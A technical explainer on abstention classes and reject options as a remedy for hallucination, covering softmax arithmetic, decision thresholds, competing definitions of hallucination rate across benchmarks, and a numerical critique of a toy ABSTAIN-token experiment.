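# Abstention classes as a way to reduce hallucination in neural predictors

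## What an abstention class is and which errors it is meant to prevent

An abstention class is an extra output of a neural network that means "no answer". A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses normally has three outputs, one per animal, and its answer is whichever output gets the highest probability. With an abstention class it has four, and it gives no answer when the fourth gets the highest probability. For more than half a century, engineers have built systems that can decline to decide, an ability usually called a "reject option".

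Abstention has gained a new use with language models, the networks behind chatbots, because they hallucinate, meaning that they present false answers as fact. Image classifiers and language models are both neural predictors, which map an input to probabilities over a set of possible outputs, so the same remedy could in principle work for both. A system that abstains answers a smaller share of questions (its coverage), and the hope is that a smaller share of its answers are wrong (its risk).

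### Why a classifier always favours something

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to one:

p(class i) = exp(score i) / [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + exp(score 3)]

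Suppose a photograph gets a score of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for horse. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing each by their total, about 11.21, gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

If the same network is given a picture of television static, no animal is right, but the three probabilities still sum to one, so at least one of them must be a third or more. Giving all three animals low scores does not help, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 10 from all three scores above gives the same 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The closest the network can come to "none of these" is three equal scores, and ordinary training on animal photographs does not train it to give equal scores for static.

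In practice, classifiers rarely spread probability evenly over the classes when an input belongs to none of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then gave it random noise. The top digit received an average probability of 91%, compared with the 10% it would get from an even spread over the ten digits. For images of printed characters, the average was 92%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point to the exponential in softmax, which grows so fast that a small increase in one score can change the probabilities a lot.

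### What a fourth output changes

Suppose the network has a fourth output, "abstain", which scores 0 on the first photograph. Since exp(0) is 1, the total rises to 12.21 and the probabilities become 0.61 for cat, 0.22 for dog, 0.09 for horse and 0.08 for abstain. If the abstain score were 4 instead, abstain would have a probability of 0.83 and cat would fall to 0.11. In both cases the ratios between the animal probabilities stay the same (cat is still 2.7 times as likely as dog), and the four probabilities sum to one. The network must still favour some output, but it can now favour one that isn't a claim about the picture.

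Training determines whether the network chooses the abstention output on the right inputs. The usual measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. *All We Also Need Is ABSTAIN* (Kanber, 2025) adds a single abstention output and leaves this loss unchanged, so the new output is trained like any other label. For any output that is not the correct label, the slope of the loss with respect to its score equals its current probability, which is positive, so each training step pushes the score down. If no training example is labelled "abstain", the abstention output is never correct, and training drives its probability towards zero on everything in the training set.

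When an example is labelled "abstain", training raises the abstain score instead of lowering it, because the slope of the loss with respect to that score is the abstain probability minus one, which is negative. Raising the abstain probability from 0.08 to 0.83 on such an example cuts the loss from about 2.5 to 0.19.

An abstention class depends mostly on its training examples, which someone has to supply. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe adding artificial outliers to the training set as an additional class. They say the outliers have to be representative of the novel inputs that the system will meet, and they warn that generated outliers can introduce an unintended bias.

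A language model is the same kind of predictor with a much larger set of outputs. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small classifications, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write out as

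p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The loss carries over as well: *R-Tuning* (2023), a method for training language models to express doubt, uses ordinary cross-entropy averaged over the tokens. The forced choice thus returns at every step. Once a sentence has got as far as "She was born on", a date is by far the likeliest continuation, whether or not the training text contained the right one. But there is a difference from the animal classifier. The vocabulary of a language model already contains the words "I", "don't" and "know", so it has a way to abstain before anyone adds an output, provided that it takes that way early enough in the sentence.

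### Three situations that call for abstaining

A predictor can lack a basis for its answer in different ways, and much of the confusion about abstention comes from treating them as the same.

An *unfamiliar input*, also called an out-of-distribution input, is unlike anything in the training data. An example is random noise shown to a digit classifier.

An *unknown fact* is a fact the model never learned reliably, although the question about it looks ordinary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Training text contains many birthdays, but most people's appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, or never, while Einstein's appears many times.

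An *unanswerable question* has no correct answer, or none in the supplied text. One test question that Kalai and colleagues describe asks which of two people who fled the scene of a bombing probably planted the bomb. The text gives no grounds for choosing between them, and the answer key lists "I don't know" as correct.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, formalizes part of this distinction by treating answerability as a function of the question alone, a(x), and confidence as a function of the question and the model's response, c(x, y). (It also includes a third reason to abstain, that a request or response conflicts with human values, but this is separate from preventing false answers.) A person can label an unanswerable question "abstain" once, because no model can answer it. Whether a fact is unknown depends on the particular model and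 its point in training, so that label has to come from testing the model, and it goes out of date if the model later learns the fact.

A method that succeeds on one of the three may fail on another, because the signals differ. Hendrickx and colleagues separate novelty rejection, for inputs too dissimilar to the training data, from ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model has not captured the true relation between input and answer. Novelty depends on how common such inputs are, P(X) in their notation, and ambiguity depends on how the answers are distributed for a given input, P(Y|X). A detector that estimates only P(X) can flag static but not the birthday question, which looks like thousands of others. Unknown facts are closer to ambiguity than to novelty.

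The signals can even conflict. Kalai and colleagues mention the question "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" It may be rare in training data, where the familiar riddle compares feathers with something else or in other amounts, and some models may get it wrong. But it has an easy correct answer, which a model that abstained on everything unusual would fail to give.

The evidence on whether abstention transfers in language models is mixed. Wen and colleagues report that R-Tuning describes abstention as a skill independent of the task, while another group found that models trained to abstain struggled to do so in new domains. Transfer between subjects is also an easier test than transfer between the three situations. A network that has learned to abstain on scrambled input can recognise that kind of unfamiliar input, but how it handles a well-formed question about an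 obscure person still has to be measured.

### When abstaining pays

Abstaining has a cost too, since the withheld answer might have been right. Let a right answer earn 1 point, abstaining 0, and a wrong answer lose L points, the error penalty. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when p + pL > L, or

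p > L / (1 + L)

For penalties of 1, 3 and 9 the thresholds are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A predictor that is 80% likely to be right should answer under the first two and abstain under the third:

| Error penalty L | Answer only if p exceeds | Expected score from answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1.0 |

With no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero, and a guess never scores worse than abstaining. The same reasoning applies to scoring schemes that also reward abstention. A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) tells a language model that it will get 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an incorrect answer. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, so the threshold is 0.7.

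The classical form of the rule comes from Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which uses losses instead of the points used above. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) restate it in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. They assign one loss to a misclassification and another to a rejection, and the best strategy is to reject whenever the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the loss for rejecting. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, this means rejecting when the highest class probability is at most 1 − c, the form given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). This agrees with the points version. Measured from the full point for a right answer, abstaining loses 1 and an error loses 1 + L. Rescaling so that an error loses 1 gives c = 1/(1 + L), so the threshold 1 − c is L/(1 + L).

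With K classes, the highest probability is at least 1/K, so the rule never leads to abstention unless L is larger than 1/(K − 1). For example, a yes-or-no classifier with a penalty of L = 1 should always answer, because its more probable option is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

This assumes that p is the true probability of being right, but a softmax output may be far from it. Hendrickx and colleagues caution that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are themselves estimated from data. For example, when the digit classifier gives a noise image the average confidence of 91%, that confidence exceeds even the threshold for L = 9. The classifier therefore answers, and it always loses nine points because no digit is correct.

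Adding an abstention class does not implement the rule by itself either, because the cross-entropy loss does not include the penalty L. Given enough data, the abstain probability approaches the share of similar training examples labeled "abstain". A network that picks its largest output will therefore abstain when that share is larger than the share for any single answer, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. A developer who cares about the penalty has to build it in, for instance through the mix of training examples, the reward used in training, or a threshold applied to the probabilities afterwards.

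### Where the option can sit

In the strict sense, an abstention class is an output of the network itself. Hendrickx and colleagues call this an integrated rejector. The network learns to answer and to abstain together, so each can adjust to the other, but changing how often it abstains can mean retraining it from scratch.

A threshold outside the network leaves the predictor unchanged. The predictor produces an answer and a confidence score, often the highest softmax probability, and a separate rule withholds the answer if the score is too low. Changing the threshold requires no retraining. The score does not have to be an accurate probability, as long as it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Softmax can therefore be useful here despite its 91% confidence on noise images. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a randomly chosen digit image scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about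 90% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

The remaining option, open only to systems that produce text, is to abstain in ordinary words, such as "I don't know." *R-Tuning* uses a variant in which the model first answers and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure. Kanber objects that the model must learn a worded refusal as a sequence of several tokens, which can be fragile when the prompt changes, whereas a dedicated token is a single training target. Wordings also vary, so an evaluator needs keyword rules, another model or a human reader to decide whether a reply counts as abstaining. But "I don't know" already occurs with its usual meaning in the text on which the model first trained, whereas a newly added token is absent from that text.

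A system can use more than one of these. The *I-CALM* prompt requires a model that has written "I don't know" to add its best guess, with a confidence between 0 and 1, which would let a program outside the model overrule the abstention.

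## How hallucination rates are measured

To test whether abstention reduces hallucination, researchers usually ask a language model short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. A grader, normally another language model, compares every reply with an answer key and marks it as right, wrong or an abstention. Researchers then calculate the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by one of at least three different denominators.

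### One tally, three rates

Suppose a model gets 57 of 100 questions right and 37 wrong, and abstains on the other 6. Its "hallucination rate" could be any of these:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 37 / 100 | 37% |
| answers given | 37 / (57 + 37) | 39% |
| questions not answered correctly | 37 / (37 + 6) | 86% |

The first of three hallucination rates is the chance that the model gives a false answer to a question. The second, called the risk, is the chance that its answer is false when it doesn't abstain. The third is the chance that it answered falsely rather than abstaining, given that it didn't answer correctly.

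The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. About 39% of the model's answers were false, so the hallucination rate is not the share of answers that are false.

In OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues equate the hallucination rate with the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. Their example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly ("correct given attempted"), but not a hallucination rate. Subtracting "correct given attempted" from 100% gives the risk, which is the share of attempted questions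 that the model got wrong.

AA-Omniscience uses the third denominator. It consists of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and it comes from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the rate as

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, a the number of abstentions and p the number of partially correct answers, such as "25" when the key has "24.8".

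The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of models. The table shows results for four older models on SimpleQA. The counts for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o come from Wei and colleagues, and those for the other two come from OpenAI's announcement. The three rates on the right are calculated from these counts.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
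|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | 61% | 98% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate under two of the definitions and the highest under the third. It rarely answered, but about four in five of its answers were wrong.

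The third rate can also rise when a model improves. If the model in the first tally learned the answers to the six questions on which it abstained, it would get 63 right and 37 wrong. It would make no new errors, but its rate would rise from 86% to 100%, because wrong answers would now account for all the questions it failed to answer correctly.

### What counts as wrong, and on which questions

The line between a wrong answer and an abstention depends on the grading rules. One SimpleQA question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. Under the rules of Wei and colleagues, a reply that names the right player but adds that another may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", is incorrect, because hedging does not excuse a contradiction. The AA-Omniscience rules are more lenient toward a different kind of hedge. If a model writes that it does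 not know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been one of two philosophers, the grader should mark the reply as not attempted, even though one of the names is correct. So neither benchmark counts exactly the false answers that a model presents as known.

The graders and answer keys are slightly imperfect too. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. They also had a third person answer 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions, and estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are flawed, for example because they have two defensible answers. Errors this rare hardly matter when a model gets 60% wrong, but they can matter when comparing models that get only a few per cent wrong.

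Both benchmarks are also deliberately hard. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was incorrect, and Jackson and colleagues filtered out questions that were too easy for current models. The resulting rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. Since every question has a correct answer, these benchmarks test how models handle unknown facts, but not unanswerable questions or unfamiliar inputs.

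### Combining right and wrong answers in one score

A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero by the first and third definitions, so a benchmark also has to give some credit for correct answers. SimpleQA's summary measure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of its answers that were right. With N questions, A answers and C correct answers, this simplifies to

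F = 2C / (N + A)

For the first tally, F is 114/194, or 59%.

Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score can reward guessing. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, its F-score is 2C / (N + A). If it then answers one more question, with probability p of being right, its expected score becomes 2(C + p) / (N + A + 1). This is higher than before whenever p is greater than C / (N + A), which is half the current F-score. Models with lower scores can therefore gain from less reliable guesses. A guess must have more than a 29.5% chance of being right to raise the expected score of a model with an F-score of 59%, but only more than a 10% chance for a model with an F-score of 20%.

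To avoid this loophole, Wei and colleagues suggest instead using the points system described earlier, with a fixed penalty L for each wrong answer. With L = 9, the total is positive only if more than 90% of the answers given are right, and none of the eight models they tested in 2024 achieved this. They concede that any choice of penalty is somewhat arbitrary.

AA-Omniscience sets the penalty for a wrong answer at L = 1. Its main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, which is 57 − 37 = 20 for the first tally. Although the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025 scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues consider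 this a limitation, though no model came close to always abstaining (the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions). They mention lowering the penalty to 0.5, in which case guessing would raise the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeded one in three, instead of one in two.

### The newest models

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark, without the questions that had become too easy. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

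If the most accurate model answered 79% of all questions correctly, and the difference between right and wrong answers is 67 percentage points, it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is about 13% of the answers it gave, leaving aside partially correct ones. The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right, which is 12 out of 21 percentage points, or about 57%.

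Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are both at 4%, which means they gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. It has only 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very few for a current language model.

A small model can have a low hallucination rate because declining to answer doesn't require much knowledge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model with no ability in Māori can decline to answer, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be correct. A low hallucination rate may therefore mean that a model estimates this well, or that it has little knowledge and seldom answers. Telling these cases apart also requires the number of questions the model answered.

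### Coverage and risk

For this reason, researchers who study abstention usually report coverage (the share of questions answered) separately from risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). The model in the first tally has 94% coverage and 39% risk.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show what goes wrong without this separation in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. They compare the two on accuracy and on wrong answers as a share of all questions. The other rows below apply the remaining measures to the same two models:

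| Measure | Answers 5%, 99% of them right | Answers 80%, 90% of them right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Wrong, of answers given (risk) | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 0.05% | 29% |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 1 | 4.9 | 64 |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

The cautious model has the lower hallucination rate on every measure, and the second model has the higher accuracy. If each error carries a penalty L, the second model scores higher until L reaches about 8.4. A user who knows how heavily to penalize errors can choose between the two on that basis. But none of these scores shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second model might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

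Zhang and colleagues also point out that abstaining more can lower a hallucination rate even when the abstentions are random. If a coin toss decides whether to withhold each answer in the tally of 57 right, 37 wrong and 6 abstained, on average 28.5 right answers, 18.5 wrong ones and 53 abstentions remain. Wrong answers fall from 37% to 18.5% of all questions, and the AA-Omniscience rate falls from 86% to 26%. The risk stays at 39%, because the coin toss removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion.

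Something similar may explain part of the large gaps between real models. In the November 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5 at its "high" setting had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. Jackson and colleagues describe Haiku as less knowledgeable but more reliable. These figures imply that Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. But excluding partially correct answers, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku produced far fewer false answers, which is useful to users, but the answers it did give were no more likely to be true.

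### The risk-coverage curve

If a system attaches a confidence score to each answer, an evaluator can see how its risk changes with its coverage. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, keeps only the first, then the first two, and so on, and works out the risk each time. Suppose a model answers five questions and, in order of confidence, the answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong:

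| Answers kept | Coverage | Wrong among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

Plotting the last column against the second gives the risk-coverage curve. To summarise it in one number, researchers use the area under the curve, or AURC:

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

where r(c) is the risk at coverage c. Lower is better. With only five answers, the average of the five risks is a fair approximation, and here it is about 0.20. If the confidence score had put all three right answers first, the average would be 0.13. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the expected risk would be 40% at every coverage, and the area would be 0.40.

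Even the perfect ordering has an AURC above zero, because the model still gets two of the five questions wrong. A lower AURC can therefore come from a more accurate model as well as from a better confidence score.

A model that has learned to abstain by itself has a single coverage and risk instead of such a curve. To compare it fairly with a system that uses a confidence threshold, Zhang and colleagues adjust the threshold until both systems answer the same share of questions, then compare their risks at this *matched coverage*. If the trained model answers 60% of the questions with a risk of 20%, it has a lower risk than the five-answer system above, which has a risk of 33% at that coverage.

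Comparing systems at the same coverage removes the advantage a system gets just from answering less often. How often a system should answer still depends on how much harm an error would do.

### Hidden and stated penalties

How a benchmark is scored also affects which methods look worth adopting. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this by running four frontier models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

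A simple consistency check made the models abstain. The model answers the question twice, independently. It is then given the question with both answers and checks whether they are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer, and if not, it returns "I don't know". The check involves no training, so it is not an abstention class, but it also gives up some right answers to avoid wrong ones.

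Kalai and colleagues then compared two ways of scoring. With a hidden penalty, or "closed rubric", the model sees only the question and the evaluator subtracts points for errors afterwards. With a stated penalty, or "open rubric", the prompt also explains the scoring. (The prompt describes it as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty. For example, 50% credit corresponds to L = 1.) The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it:

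| Model | Hidden, L = 0 | Hidden, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows plain accuracy, which most leaderboards publish. The check lowers every model's accuracy, and Grok 4's falls by 13 percentage points. A developer who wanted to rank higher on such a leaderboard would leave the check out.

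Yet the check did much better than withholding answers at random. When the penalty is hidden, the models' replies don't depend on L, so the difference between the first two columns is the share of questions answered wrongly. For Gemini 3 Pro, this share fell from 28% to 9%, while the share answered correctly fell from 71% to 61%. Its coverage thus fell from 99% to 70%, and its risk from 28% to 13%. GPT-5's risk fell from 47% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained on about a third of the questions, had a smaller fall in risk, from 45% to 37%.

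When the prompt states the penalty, the check improves all the scores. At L = 0, errors carry no penalty and abstaining is pointless, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The extra one or two points of accuracy in that condition come from having a second attempt and don't measure the value of abstaining. They argue that a reliable system should guess when the rules favour guessing and abstain when they don't, and a benchmark can test this only if the system knows the rules.

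Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour even without the check. At L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. When the prompt instead said that errors carried no penalty and told the model to make its best guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Part of the difference between models on an ordinary accuracy leaderboard therefore reflects how willing they are to guess.

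Two smaller OpenAI models show this most clearly. When the prompt did not mention scoring, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. When the prompt asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

Kalai and colleagues also tried stated penalties of 3 and 9, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 75% or 90% likely to be right, respectively. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at both penalties, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, which is below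 the threshold set in the prompt. The check raised the scores at these penalties too.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating the penalty has a drawback, because people rarely include a confidence threshold in real prompts. A test with a hidden penalty is closer to ordinary use in this respect. It can also show whether a model, without being told, treats a mistake about an elevator's capacity as worse than one about an acronym, though Kalai and colleagues expect such harms to be hard to score. Good results with a stated penalty show that a model can adjust how often it abstains when given the stakes, but they don't measure how often it will hallucinate when a user just asks a question.

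Some evaluators already tell models that wrong answers carry no penalty. The research group Epoch AI does this when it runs *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised version of SimpleQA, and adds in the prompt that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know". It then reports the share of correct answers. This is a sensible way to measure how much a model knows, but the prompt discourages abstention, so the errors do not show how often the same model would hallucinate if it were free to decline.

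### Tests on which silence scores perfectly

Hallucination rates can be misleading when every question in a test calls for abstention. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and left the space for supporting text empty. The correct reply was always to abstain, so any answer counted as a hallucination, even if it was true. Three OpenAI models with no instruction to abstain answered every question, so their hallucination rates were 100%. Adding a program that blocks poorly supported answers reduced the rates to between 0% and 2%.

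A program that replied "abstain" to every input would also have reached 0%. Hintsanen notes that this test measures only whether a system enforces abstention, and also ran a second test in which the supplied text answered 10 of 50 questions. The second test still favours abstaining, because a program that always did so would be right on the other 40 questions, giving it 80% "accuracy" with no hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini with the blocking program also scored 80%, but hallucinated on 20% of the questions.

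The ten answerable questions test whether a method is too cautious. When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had no hallucinations on the 50 questions, but each declined one of the ten it could have answered from the text. The blocking program declined none of them. A difference of one question in ten is too small to show which method abstains too often.

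## A toy network with one ABSTAIN token

In Kanber's first experiment, posted in October 2025, a small network takes one token as input and predicts another, with no natural language involved. Kanber compares it with a version that has an extra ABSTAIN output. With that output, the hallucination rate on tokens that appeared in none of the training facts fell from 95% to 0%. But the experiment is small enough to check by arithmetic, and doing so shows that the procedure that produced the "abstain" examples may also have trained the network on the test questions.

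### The facts and the network

Each fact is an arbitrary pair of tokens, such as 7 → 53, where 7 is the input and 53 the right answer. Twenty common facts appear 100 times each in the training set, twenty rare facts appear once each, and twenty unseen facts never appear. The training set therefore has 2,020 examples.

The network begins with an embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each of the 100 possible input tokens. A hidden layer of 64 units combines these numbers, and an output layer gives a score to each of the 100 possible answers, or 101 with ABSTAIN. Training uses Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, with a learning rate of 0.01. It takes one example at a time and makes 50 passes through the training set. A rare fact thus comes up 50 times in all, which is enough for the baseline network to memorise it. (Anyone rebuilding the network would have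 to choose the length of the embedding lists, which the paper does not give.)

The embeddings normally start as random numbers, and training changes only the embeddings of tokens that occur in the training examples. When the baseline gets an unseen token, it computes its answer from that token's initial random embedding, which contains no information about the right answer.

### Corrupted inputs as abstention examples

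Kanber makes the abstention examples by damaging ordinary training examples, a procedure called corruption augmentation:

1. Keep the whole original training set.
2. Go through its examples, and copy each one with probability p, the corruption rate.
3. Damage the input of each copy. In this experiment, a random offset changes the token's number, so that 7 might become 38.
4. Replace the copy's answer with ABSTAIN and add the copy to the training set.

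At the main corruption rate of 0.2, this adds about 404 examples to the original 2,020. For longer inputs, Kanber suggests shuffling the tokens, replacing some with random ones, or adding noise to their embeddings.

The method is based on the idea that corrupted inputs are gibberish with no valid answer, so a network trained to abstain on them should learn to abstain on anything incoherent. This reasoning suits a scrambled sentence better than a single token, because shifting 7 to 38 produces another ordinary token, which may have its own right answer.

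### Results

Kanber counts a prediction as a hallucination if it is wrong and the network gave it a probability above 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of all predictions in a group that meet both conditions, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.4 does not count. These are the results at a corruption rate of 0.2, as the number of facts out of the 20 in each group:

| Outcome | Common facts | Rare facts | Unseen facts |
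|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: right | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Baseline: hallucinated | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| With ABSTAIN: right | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| With ABSTAIN: hallucinated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With ABSTAIN: abstained | 0 | 9 | 20 |

The baseline got all 20 unseen facts wrong, 19 of them with a probability above 0.5. The network with ABSTAIN made no errors, but it abstained on 9 of the 20 rare facts.

Over all 60 questions, the baseline gave 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, while the network with ABSTAIN gave 31 right answers and abstained 29 times. With an error penalty of L, the baseline scores 40 − 20L and the network with ABSTAIN scores 31, so the latter scores higher whenever L is above 0.45. This threshold depends on the share of impossible questions, which is a third in this test. With fewer unseen facts, the penalty would have to be higher to offset the nine lost right answers.

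The network abstained on nine of the 20 rare facts, although the baseline answered all 20 correctly after the same number of passes. This is over-abstention, because the network could have learned those nine facts. Kanber describes the results as "calibrated uncertainty" because every answer the network gave was right, but lists the over-abstention as a limitation and suggests adapting the corruption rate to how often a fact occurs.

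The pattern hardly changed when Kanber varied the corruption rate:

| Corruption rate | Unseen: hallucinated | Unseen: abstained | Rare: right | Rare: abstained | Common: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 100% | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 100% | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 100% | 55% | 45% | 100% |
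| 0.30 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

As the corruption rate rose sixfold, the network abstained on 8, 9, 10, 9, 9 and 10 of 20 rare facts. Kanber says that higher rates increased abstention on these facts, but the counts show little trend.

The 0% hallucination rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 unseen tokens. If the true rate were 14%, the chance of seeing no hallucinations in 20 independent tries would still be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The zeros at all six corruption rates make a true rate that high less likely, but how much less depends on whether the runs shared the same test tokens. Kanber also reports consistent results with other random seeds and with 50 common and 50 rare facts, but doesn't give the figures. Those 100 facts would use all 100 input tokens and leave none for the unseen group, so those runs must have had a larger vocabulary or some facts that shared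 an input.

### Whether corruption reached the test tokens

Suppose corruption shifts token 7 to 38, one of the 20 unseen tokens. The network then trains on 38 → ABSTAIN, and abstaining on 38 later counts as correct in the test. The network has memorised that response just as it memorised 7 → 53.

How often this happened depends on the range of the offsets, which the paper does not state. The simplest assumption is that a corrupted token is equally likely to land on any of the 100 tokens. At a corruption rate of 0.2, the 404 corrupted examples would then hit each token about four times on average, and a token's chance of never being hit would be e^(−4.04), or about 2%. At a rate of 0.05, each token would be hit about once on average, and 36% of tokens would never be hit.

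The same hits would affect the rare facts. If corruption lands twice on a rare token, the training set has one example with the right answer and two with ABSTAIN, all for an identical input. The network cannot tell them apart, so the best it can do is give ABSTAIN a probability of two thirds, and it abstains. A single hit produces a tie. The next table shows what uniform offsets predict, with half of the ties counted as abstentions:

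| Corruption rate | Average hits per token | Unseen tokens never hit (of 20) | Rare facts withheld, predicted | Rare facts withheld, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 45% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 73% | 45% |
| 0.15 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 95% | 45% |
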